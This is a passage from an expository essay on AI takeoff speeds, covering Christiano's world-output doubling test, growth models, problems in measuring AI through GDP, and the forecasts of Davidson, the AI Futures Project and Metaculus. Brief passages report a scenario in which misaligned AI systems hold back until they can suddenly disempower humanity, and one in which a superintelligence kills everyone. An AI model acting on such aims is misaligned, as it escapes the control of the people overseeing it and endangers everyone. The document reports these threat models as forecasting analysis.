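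Christiano had used the same long history before he proposed the test. In *Hyperbolic growth* (2017), he listed how long each doubling of world output had taken since AD 0, starting with 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. None took less than a third as long as the one before. He guessed that future doublings might take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, which is a slow takeoff at every interval. But he noted that growth had been slowing for forty years. A commenter suggested that the fastest growth might already be over, since the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its annual growth fell from about 6% to about 3.5%.

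In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson divides each doubling time by the next, and calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. He calculates from Roodman's data that the ratio has not exceeded 2.7 in the last five thousand years, but his best guess for AI is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. He gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8, and thought it plausible that every ratio would stay below 2. Like the additive model, his best guess has an abrupt change as AI becomes important and gentler acceleration afterwards.

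History does not clearly favour the hyperbolic curve over the additive model, because something close to the additive model can describe the past as well. Roodman describes a model by Robin Hanson that treats two million years of world output as a sum of exponential terms, each growing at its own constant rate. The faster terms start out tiny and take over one after another, as AI output does in the table above. Hanson projects that the next term will have a doubling time measured in days, which would make takeoff fast by a wide margin in both the 12/48-month and 6/24-month versions. On Roodman's graph, by contrast, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small waves around a straight line. The choice between the two models depends on whether AI resembles a new, separately growing part of the economy or a continuation of the feedback between output and invention that has driven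 growth so far.

### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the additive model implies

When Christiano replied to the post, he thought AI output was already more than tripling each year. In the bare model, that pace would eventually produce a fast takeoff under the 12/48-month definition. But he expected several features of the real economy, mainly complementarity, to slow the takeoff.

A programmer with an AI assistant may get more done than the two would separately. When AI and human work complement each other in this way, AI adds noticeably to output while it is still weak, which brings some of the growth forward. To see how much this matters, replace the sum 1 + *A* with (1 + *A*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else. With perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and the formula reduces to the sum. The same steps as before put the boundary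 at roughly *g* = (1 + 2^ρ)^(1/ρ), and solving for it exactly gives these values:

| σ | Total output when AI alone could match everything else | Growth per period above which takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 2 | 3.0-fold |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.5-fold |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6-fold |

If σ is 2 and AI output grows fivefold a year, the takeoff is slow in the 12/48-month version, whereas it was fast with perfect substitutes. These values of σ are all well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks. At 0.3, bottlenecks could prevent the doubling altogether.

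One form of complementarity comes from "horizon length", the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If AI handles tasks that take a person an hour but not ones that take a month, people will divide long projects into pieces, check the results and decide what comes next. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) assumes for simplicity that horizon length quadruples every year, and gives 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that year. At that pace, AI would need about five years to progress from that to tasks that take a person a full working year. That is long enough for a four-year doubling, provided that AI is useful enough in the meantime. But the GPT-5 figure is for tasks it completes half the time, and the horizon is shorter for anyone who needs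 more reliable work.

Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough for forecasters to ignore, and cited Amdahl's law, the computing version of the bottleneck argument. If people are the slow part of a process, a business has a strong reason to remove them as soon as it can. Christiano accepted that full automation has big advantages, and that they make low complementarity plausible. The argument is strongest for work done entirely on computers. It is weaker where people supply something AI lacks, such as hands or legal responsibility, because the business then can't remove them.

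Capital also limits growth, because new AI workers need computers to run on and equipment to use. Coey suggests modelling digital workers like machines, as a stock that investment in AI builds up and that wears out over time, so their number can grow only as fast as businesses can pay for them. In Davidson's growth model, even infinite cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold while physical capital and technology stay fixed. A fourfold rise is still two doublings, which could in principle happen quickly, so scarce capital alone does not guarantee a slow takeoff.

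In AI research, extra researchers also run short of computers for experiments and get in one another's way. Christiano did not think any of these obstacles alone would make takeoff slow, but each means that AI must progress faster for takeoff to be fast.

He also pointed out that part of AI's growth has come from rapid increases in investment, which may not last. Suppose AI output grows fivefold a year because investment doubles and each dollar buys 2.5 times as much. If investment then levels off, AI output grows only 2.5-fold a year, which is below the boundary in the 12/48-month version. Annual investment of $1 billion can double many times, but five doublings from $500 billion would bring it to $16 trillion, a substantial fraction of world output. The closer investment is to this limit when AI becomes important, the more likely takeoff is to be slow.

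### Reasons to expect a faster one

The additive model gives AI output a fixed growth rate, but AI may speed up its own development long before it is a large part of the economy. A small minority of people work on AI research, but Christiano thought almost all AI systems might work on it, partly because AI labour is easier to move between jobs. If a few million people worked on AI research and half of all AI labour joined them, progress would accelerate noticeably once AI could do the work of millions of people, rather than billions.

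With about 3.5 billion workers in the world, AI that does the work of 5 million average workers adds only about 0.14% to human labour. If its growth then rose from threefold to tenfold a year, it would match all human labour in about three years instead of six, and takeoff would be fast either way. Christiano noted that wages in AI research are at least ten times the average and perhaps a hundred times. At those wages, the AI's work would be worth between 1.4% and 14% of all human labour, so more of its contribution would appear in output early. But he doubted that payments to AI companies could reach a large fraction of GDP before AI became transformative.

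Davidson's forecasts suggest how much this head start matters. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave about a 50% chance that AI would take less than three years to go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy to doing all of them. When he counted only tasks in AI research, the chance fell to about 30%. He expects that by the time AI can do 20% of work in general, it will have automated more than 20% of AI research and will therefore already be improving faster.

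Adding more AI can also become more valuable over time. Christiano thought the economic returns to running more AIs were very small when he wrote, but would eventually be at least as high as the returns to adding human workers. Suppose effective computing power grows fourfold a year. If AI output rises with the square root of computing power, it doubles each year, and world output never doubles within a year. Once AI output rises in direct proportion to computing power, it grows fourfold a year, which is above the boundary for perfect substitutes, even though technical progress is no faster. Higher returns would also attract more investment, which could offset the slowdown in spending described above, particularly if transformative AI arrives soon.

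This possibility makes it risky to forecast takeoff only from the past growth of AI output. Complementarity means AI must grow faster to produce a fast takeoff, but rising returns and automated research also speed up AI growth. Christiano placed most of his probability for a fast takeoff close to the boundary, where small differences determine whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. In the additive model with everything else fixed, if AI output grows 2.9-fold a year, world output rises 2.1-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff is slow. If AI output grows 3.2-fold a year, world output rises 1.8-fold over those four years, and the takeoff is fast. People would have nearly the same warning in both cases.

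## Whether GDP statistics would show a takeoff

The doubling test requires a measure of world output. National statisticians measure output by adding up the quantities of many goods and services, and they have to choose which prices to use as weights. If AI makes some goods far cheaper but not others, that choice can determine whether measured output doubles.

### How prices turn quantities into growth

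The simplest way to calculate real GDP is to value every year's quantities at one fixed year's prices. Statisticians in most rich countries now use chaining instead, comparing each period with the next and multiplying the results together. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses a chained Fisher index. For each pair of periods, it calculates growth once at the earlier prices and once at the later prices, then takes the square root of the product.

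Suppose people buy 50 meals and 50 translations, all at $1 each. AI then makes translations 100 times cheaper, and people buy ten times as many, while the price and number of meals stay the same.

| Method | Measured rise in output |
|---|---|
| Old prices throughout ($100 to $550) | 450% |
| New prices throughout ($50.50 to $55) | 9% |
| Chained, whole change in one yearly step | 145% |
| Chained, change spread over four quarterly steps | 87% |
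| Chained, change spread over ten yearly steps | 83% |

The 500 translations count for $500 at old prices and $5 at new prices. Chaining gives results in between because each further increase in the number of translations adds less as their share of spending falls from half to 9%. The starting and ending prices and quantities are the same in every row. But if the change happens within a year, measured output more than doubles when chained by year and does not when chained by quarter.

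One objection to Christiano's definition is based on this loss of weight. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy either ten times cheaper or 10,000 times cheaper, and barely affects the other half. If quantities respond to prices as they do in the example, output chained in small steps rises by 52% in the first case and 98% in the second. Neither is a doubling, although AI is a thousand times better at producing half of everything in the second case than in the first. Christiano wanted to know whether AGI will arrive in a world that AI has already made strange, and for that purpose the two cases are very different.

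### Should goods lose weight when they become cheap?

John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) argues that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. Yet Wentworth guesses that the equivalent of a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made one. He estimates that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion, which he considers conservative. At recent prices, all the transistors of 1960 were worth practically nothing, so the growth in transistors since then adds little to real GDP.

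Wentworth used to treat the smoothness of GDP as fairly strong evidence for a gradual takeoff. He now considers it almost worthless, because GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI once statisticians recalculated it at post-jump prices. If he is right, the smooth path of British GDP through the Industrial Revolution is also weak evidence for slow takeoff.

Wentworth's argument fits fixed prices better than chained ones. A commenter on his essay pointed out that chaining is standard for real GDP, and that the BEA adopted it in the 1990s partly because computer prices had fallen so much. Under chaining, growth during a jump is measured using prices from around that time, and changing the reference year later doesn't erase it. Wentworth acknowledges that chained GDP can grow well for a few years when one sector takes off, before falling prices reduce the sector's weight.

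How much of a jump shows up in GDP therefore depends on how much people were already spending on the affected goods. In the example, translations made up half of spending. If they had made up 1%, the same change in a single yearly step would have raised measured output by only about 4%.

Another commenter defended the way goods lose weight in GDP as they become cheaper. Prices reflect how much people value a little more of each good, so it can be correct for GDP to barely change when something that hardly matters becomes far cheaper. For example, wine made in 2058 can't be bought until 2058 and may be cheap from then on, but nobody would call that a revolution. Wentworth replied that a good measure of consumer benefit may not be good for predicting technology. His reply is more relevant here because Christiano uses output as a sign of how powerful AI has become.

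### New goods after full automation

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Philip Trammell (2026) argues that measured growth might stay modest even if machines could do everything. Chained GDP growth is roughly the average growth rate of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. A new good can pull this average down while making everyone better off.

In one of his examples, people at first consume only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%, even though they have as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music as well. If the string quartets later disappeared, real GDP would be lower than if nobody had ever invented them, even though people would be consuming the same amount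 of food.

The effect could be large after full automation. Suppose robots double the quantity of every existing good each year, but those goods have shrunk to 2% of spending, and the other 98% goes to new goods whose output grows by 1% a year. Measured growth is then about 3%, the same as today. This differs from the bottleneck argument, in which slow tasks hold back production. Here, production of everything people now buy doubles every year, but GDP growth stays at today's rate because people spend most of their money on new goods.

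Trammell considers this possible but not certain. He finds the case for explosive growth powerful, because robots that can build more robots could multiply extremely quickly. But he gives about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds back GDP before growth has risen tenfold. Including cases where full automation itself brings only modest growth, he gives about a one in two chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate. Ten times 3% is 30% a year, well short of a one-year doubling. He counts only a peak that lasts while output grows tenfold, so a single brief doubling could still occur.

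Valuing everything at old prices would not solve the problem. Wentworth thinks GDP at 1960 prices gives roughly the right idea of how strange the present would look to someone from 1960, but Trammell offers the counterexample of an ocean turning into orange juice. Measured at the old price of juice, output would be astronomical, but people would have gained only free juice.

### AI work that the accounts miss

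Even with ideal prices, much of what AI does is hard to find in the national accounts. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for an AI code generator and sells a program for $100. GDP correctly rises by $100, not $125, because it counts only final goods and the price of the program already covers the cost of the AI. Any gain in productivity should appear in the software company's profits, but statisticians cannot separate it from everything else that affects those profits.

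AI labour inside the laboratories is a more serious omission. A company doesn't sell the research it does for its own use, so that research has no market price. US statisticians count it as investment and value it mainly by surveying what organisations spend. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year running AI researchers, and better software then lets the same computers do the work of ten times as many. Spending has not changed, so measured investment hardly changes unless statisticians adjust for the improvement. Christiano considered it unlikely but coherent that AI would replace human researchers before it affected the physical economy. In that case, research could increase enormously with little effect on measured GDP until new products reached customers.

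GDP also misses the value of free services. A chatbot that costs its users nothing adds no sales revenue, however useful it is. A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined a pill that gives people 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill started out expensive and gradually became cheaper, it would raise GDP a lot. If it were very cheap from the first day, it would add little to GDP and would ruin much of the healthcare industry, so output might appear to fall. Trammell thinks surveys could in principle measure the value of free products by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up.

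In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to estimate AI production directly. They started from the electricity that US data centres use, worked out how much computing this implies, and adjusted for improvements in AI models. Spending on AI computing grew by roughly 144% a year in 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the price of AI output at a fixed level of performance fell by about 94% a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much as the year before. They estimate that AI production, including the training of new models, grew by more than 2,200% a year after adjusting for quality.

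They also calculate an "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as if it were a separate country that imports labour and electricity. It came to about $250 billion in 2025. At 2023 prices, the same output was worth $31 trillion, about as much as the US economy produces in a year. AI does not yet matter as much as the rest of the economy combined, so the second figure mostly illustrates how old prices exaggerate the value of goods that have become cheap.

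AI GDP grew about 2.4-fold a year in current dollars and about 27-fold after adjusting for quality. These figures also fall on opposite sides of the threefold annual growth that separates slow from fast takeoff in Christiano's additive model. The dollar figure seems closer to the right input, because the model adds AI output to everything else according to its value. Someone who used the adjusted figure would expect a very fast takeoff from the same data.

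Korinek and McKelvey base their quality adjustment on benchmark scores, whose link to economic value they acknowledge is uncertain. If all the improvement they measure had passed into final output, US growth would have been about two percentage points higher in 2024 and four higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that current mismeasurement is large. Earlier researchers who asked whether statisticians had missed the benefits of the internet did find errors, but they were too small to explain the slowdown in productivity.

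They expect AI to differ eventually because it may replace human labour instead of assisting it. Once AI can do a worker's job, buyers will compare its price with the worker's wage instead of the price of last year's AI. Its price might then stop falling so fast, and growth that had been invisible in GDP could appear there quite abruptly. That would bias the doubling test towards fast takeoff, since GDP would record the final acceleration but miss the long build-up before it.

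*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, notes that the US accounts have no line item for AI. The bureau's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of 2026 (Arora, 2026). These would cover the production of AI, such as data centres and algorithms, but not its full effect on other industries. Coyle and Poquiz, two Cambridge researchers, want statisticians to also measure the tasks that AI performs and the results.

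### Chips and data centres

Investment in AI is much easier to see in GDP statistics than the work AI does. A new data centre counts as output while people are building it, before it runs any AI, and counts just as much if it later stands half empty. According to Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters A* (2026), Wells Fargo attributes about a quarter of US growth over the past year to AI spending. An analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the share at 39% for the first nine months of 2025. One of its writers told ColoradoBiz that this was probably the maximum, since the total included software, computers and research with no connection to AI.

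Imports complicate these estimates. When a US company buys a $1 million chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for the import. The two entries cancel, leaving US GDP unchanged, so it is misleading to say that chip imports drag down growth. World GDP counts the chip once, as Taiwanese output, so it would include part of the boom that US GDP leaves out.

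Data-centre construction alone is unlikely to produce a false doubling. World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so another trillion dollars of construction and equipment would add less than 1%. Such spending could more easily mislead people who look for the first signs of a takeoff in small changes in growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds a sharp rise in data-centre investment but only small effects of AI on productivity so far.

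### When the figures would arrive

The BEA publishes its first estimate of a quarter's growth about a month after the quarter ends and its third after about three months. On 30 September 2026 it raised its figure for the second quarter by 0.7 percentage points, to an annual rate of 2.2%.

Suppose US output doubled at a steady rate between 1 January and 30 June. The first estimate for January to March would appear in late April and show output about 20% higher than in the previous quarter. Nobody would mistake that for ordinary growth, since it is more than twice the largest quarterly swing of the pandemic. But by late April, output would already be 59% above its level on 1 January. The estimate for April to June would appear a month after the doubling had finished. Because it is an average over the quarter, it would put output only about 70% above the level before the doubling began. Official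 statistics would not show a full doubling until the July to September estimate appeared in late October.

World totals take longer, because the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assemble them from national figures, and some countries publish theirs late. The first reasonably complete estimate for a given year would probably come the following spring. These delays don't change whether a takeoff was fast or slow, and they matter little for a doubling that takes four years. But world GDP figures would arrive too late to warn of a six-month doubling.

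### Defences of GDP

Christiano accepts that the result of his test may depend on how output is measured. In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he expected some reasonable measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how AI research is valued relative to other intellectual work. He thought the most charitable reading of his prediction would use the present value of everything people are producing, as estimated by "alien accountants" looking at Earth. On that reading, he considered a fast takeoff fairly unlikely.

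The accountants would value research by the benefits it eventually brings. If $50 billion of AI research will lead to benefits with a present value of $5 trillion, they would record $5 trillion, while national statisticians would record about $50 billion. This method would account for the unmeasured work inside laboratories, but nobody could apply it in time, because valuing the research requires knowing how the takeoff turns out. It also loses the advantage of using published figures.

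The leading country's GDP is a more practical measure than world GDP because its statistics arrive sooner and slower growth elsewhere doesn't dilute them. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output in a year while the rest of the world stood still, world output would rise by only 25%. National figures can be distorted, however. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there, and AI companies could also move valuable software between countries. This matters less for an economy as large as the United States or China.

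Trammell offers a more limited defence of GDP. Higher GDP goes with greater prosperity across countries and over time within one country, but he doubts that this holds when comparing different possible futures. He still thinks that if people's spending roughly follows their attention, GDP may be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, which is close to what Christiano wanted to capture.

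A one-year doubling would also be too large for a revision of 0.7 points or a gap of four points to hide. A four-year doubling, which requires growth of about 19% a year, would be easier to miss. If statisticians missed four points of that growth, they would report 15% a year and a total rise of 75% over four years. A one-year doubling soon afterwards would then look like a fast takeoff in the statistics, although output had really doubled over four years first.

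## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Because GDP statistics can miss AI's work or record it late, some forecasters measure takeoff by what AI can do. Tom Davidson and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, have developed detailed measures of this kind. Both express takeoff speed as a length of time, and either can give a different result from the doubling test for the same future. People may therefore seem to disagree when they expect the same events, or use "fast takeoff" to predict quite different ones.

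### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson considered measuring takeoff speed by economic growth, for instance by the number of years GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. He rejected this in his full report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks limited their effect on GDP. His main measure is the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100% of them.

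Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the changes needed to use AI, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. They need not have made the changes yet, but there must be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, because world output was about $100 trillion and workers received roughly half of it. He calls 20% fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles might reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

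To estimate how long takeoff lasts, he asks how much more "effective compute" developers need to train the AI at 100% than the AI at 20%. Effective compute combines the computing power that goes into training with the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, although he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The time developers need to achieve such an increase depends on what the calculation includes:

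| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple calculation | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also automates part of the research and the economy | 5 years |
| Uncertainty about all the inputs (median result) | 3 years |

In the simple calculation, effective compute grows a little over threefold a year, or 10,000-fold in eight years. Automation shortens takeoff so much because AI speeds up its own development more at each stage, so the later stages shrink most, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains. Allowing for uncertainty shortens takeoff again, because the gap between the two AIs cannot be very large if AGI is fairly easy to build, and because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

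Davidson then adjusted these results by judgement. His 2023 probabilities, from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, assume that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff takes less than | All cognitive work | AI research only | All cognitive work, if AGI needs far less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
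| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

For the last column, Davidson lowered his median estimate of the computing power that AGI requires by a factor of 100,000. An early arrival of AGI is evidence of a fast takeoff in his framework, but not under the doubling test. In 2023 he thought AGI was unlikely by 2030. The last column is therefore relevant to people who now expect AGI sooner than he did, although he described all his probabilities as still in flux and not robust.

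### Davidson's split between capability and impact

Davidson's measure covers "capability takeoff", the speed at which AI's abilities improve. He separates this from "impact takeoff", the speed at which AI's effects on the world grow. If people succeed in aligning AI, he expects it to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years. He expects its use to take around ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Use would lag because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and organisations will resist their own replacement, and people may hesitate to hand decisions to AI even when the evidence shows it is safe.

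He isn't confident that effects will lag. A developer might keep its AI for research until the AI is superhuman and then deploy it everywhere at once. Superhuman AI might also persuade regulators by honest means to allow its use. If people fail to align AI, he expects the order to reverse. Human decisions would limit AI's impact until misaligned systems realised they could disempower humanity, after which the impact would be very sudden.

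Readers would probably call Davidson's forecast fast if they considered only the abilities of aligned AI, but slow if they considered its effect on the economy.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project splits the path to superintelligence into milestones and defines takeoff speed as the time between them. Two of the milestones depend on whether an AI company would rather give up its people or its AI.

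| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work |
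| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AI could pass the first two milestones while almost nothing changed outside the company. That makes them useful for predicting when AI will speed up its own development, but hard for outsiders to check, since no company actually has to make the choice.

AI Futures Project's forecasts moved a great deal within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates, but began using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers as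 evidence.

The largest change came in November, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

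Their methods give different dates. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending the trend in companies' own reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gives mid-2028. More importantly, most of the change depends on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and at 1.3, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2.

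METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of the main model's 33 parameters can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of November's change but kept the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

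These milestones do not determine whether takeoff is fast or slow by the doubling test. After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, one LessWrong commenter argued that superintelligence would make output double in a year or less, so if it was only a few years away, weaker AI would not have time to double output first. The argument is valid, but it assumes that growth follows superintelligence almost immediately. With Davidson's ten years of gradual deployment, the four-year doubling could happen after superintelligence arrives, and takeoff would still be slow.

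### Four futures under each measure

Four futures from the literature show how much the label given to a takeoff can depend on the definition. Where the original does not specify a date, the descriptions below add one.

The "slow rollout" follows Davidson's central guesses. AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in three years, and becomes superintelligent within another year. Businesses take ten years to put it to use, during which growth climbs gradually past 100% a year. Some years later, growth passes 300%.

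"Managed growth" resembles *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* criticises its economics, in which real GDP grows 50% in 2032 and averages 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. Suppose that world growth is 3% a year until 2032, 50% in 2032, and exactly 100% a year after that. AI takes eight years to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks.

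In the "sudden end" scenario, which Yudkowsky expects, growth stays ordinary until a superintelligence kills everyone. In "ordinary growth", the rapid scenario from the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 but growth reaches only 3.5%.

Davidson and the AI Futures Project give durations, so the table lists takeoffs of less than four years as fast and longer ones as slow. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

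| Measure | Slow rollout | Managed growth | Sudden end | Ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling test, 12/48-month version | Slow | Fast | Fast or neither | Neither |
| Doubling test, 6/24-month version | Slow | Neither | Fast or neither | Neither |
| Capability takeoff | Fast (3 years) | Slow (8 years) | Fast (1 year) | Fast (3 years) |
| Impact takeoff | Slow (10 years) | Slow (6 years) | Fast (days) | Slow (unfinished in 2050) |
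| Automated coder to superintelligence | Fast (3 years) | Slow (12 years) | Fast (months) | Fast (3 years) |
| Bostrom's classes | Moderate | Moderate | Fast | Moderate |

The slow rollout is a slow takeoff and managed growth is a fast one under the 12/48-month version, but capability takeoff reverses both labels. In the slow rollout, superintelligence exists about six years before businesses have finished adopting AI, so people could correctly forecast a slow takeoff and still have little time to prepare for superintelligence. In managed growth, more than a decade passes between the automated coder and superintelligence, but takeoff counts as fast because output rises only 64% in the four years before the first year in which it doubles.

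That verdict could also easily change, even if AI's abilities were the same. If growth had been about 10% a year from 2029 to 2031, instead of 3%, output would have doubled over the four years to the end of 2032 and takeoff would have counted as slow.

### Probabilities for the doubling test

Forecasters have given these probabilities using Christiano's test or something close to it:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
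|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018 | 30% for fast takeoff |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | 85% for fast takeoff |
| Christiano | 2022 | About a third for fast takeoff |
| Christiano | Early 2023 | 40% to 50% for fast takeoff |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | 57% for four years before one |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | 61% for eight years before two |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | 43% for any four-year doubling before 2050 |

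Kokotajlo first estimated the probability of fast takeoff at about 70%, using what he called the intuitive definition. He raised this to about 85% for the GDP definition, citing Bensinger's list of conditions that a four-year doubling must meet. The extra 15 points thus cover futures he would intuitively call slow, but where AI doesn't double output early enough.

Christiano, by contrast, gives fast takeoff a higher probability under the GDP definition. In his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he put the GDP version at 40% to 50%, with almost all of that on futures close to the boundary between fast and slow. He put scenarios in which AI skips the intermediate stages altogether below 10%, and his probability for them had been falling. His estimate under the GDP definition had therefore moved towards Kokotajlo's while he became more confident that progress would be gradual.

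The exact rule could matter because so much probability lies near the boundary. Christiano did not remember how he chose the ratio of four. He had wanted a threshold more abrupt than any historical precedent, and accepted that he had got this wrong when someone cited the two ancient cases that AI Impacts found. In his additive model, though, the ratio matters far less than the length of the shorter interval. Lowering the ratio from four to two moves the boundary only from about 2.97-fold to about 2.73-fold annual growth in AI output.

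Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered around late 2024 to bet at 2:1 that the central predictions of Christiano's essay would prove wrong, including the four-year doubling. If he meant risking $2 to win $1, he needed to be at least 67% confident. He argued that developers were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value, and that automated AI research would widen the gap.

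Christiano has since changed his timeline. In 2021 he said that if transformative AI came within ten years, takeoff would probably last about a year, with no time for broad economic effects, but he gave such an early arrival less than a 20% chance. In November 2026 he saw a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026). If all of those futures count as fast takeoffs and he keeps his 2023 odds for the rest, his chance of a fast takeoff would be 60% to 67%. That calculation is only illustrative, because growth might still take years to accelerate after superintelligence arrives.

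### How well the questions work

Forecasters often leave out the possibility that takeoff is neither fast nor slow. During the 2021 discussion, someone summarised Christiano's view as 30% fast and 70% slow. Christiano later put roughly 10% to 20% on no singularity at all. If he also put 30% on fast takeoff, that left at most 50% to 60% for slow takeoff. A guess at Yudkowsky's position in the same discussion did include a third option, with 5% on slow, 80% on fast and 15% on "something else".

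The 57% and 43% on Metaculus can both be right if a four-year doubling might never be followed by a one-year doubling. As an invented example, suppose the chances by 2050 are 20% for a slow takeoff, 15% for a fast one, and 8% for a four-year doubling with no one-year doubling after it. These add up to a 43% chance of a four-year doubling, which matches the forecast on WilliamKiely's question. The original question covers only the cases where a takeoff happens, so the chance that it is slow is 20 out of 35, or 57%. If forecasters also counted the 8% as "yes" on that question, their answer would be 28 out of 43, or 65%.

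A question can avoid this by stating its condition. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether growth will reach 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. In October 2025, 174 forecasters put the chance at 58%. This figure is explicitly conditional on human-level AI and doesn't indicate when it will arrive. But the 58% includes futures in which growth peaks at 30% and takeoff is neither fast nor slow.

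The questions based on Christiano's wording also have few forecasters. On the main question, the Metaculus estimate was 57% in both December 2024, with 221 forecasters, and October 2025, with 222. This is weak evidence that nothing relevant happened in between, because hardly anyone new took part. On the question about any four-year doubling before 2050, the estimate rose from 34% with 91 forecasters to 43% with 92. Earlier participants may have changed their minds, but a nine-point change in such a small group is little evidence about expert opinion. The median for WilliamKiely's question also doesn't show how much forecasters disagreed. In December 2024, half of the forecasts lay between 5% and 50%.

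Another problem is that Metaculus stops accepting forecasts on the main question on 1 January 2030, twenty years before the scheduled resolution. If growth begins to accelerate in 2031, nobody can revise a forecast, even though the question would be most useful then. A shorter doubling also fits more easily before the end date. To finish by 2050, an eight-year doubling must begin by about the start of 2042, whereas a four-year doubling can begin in 2046. Forecasts on the two questions can therefore differ simply because Metaculus gives them almost the same deadline.

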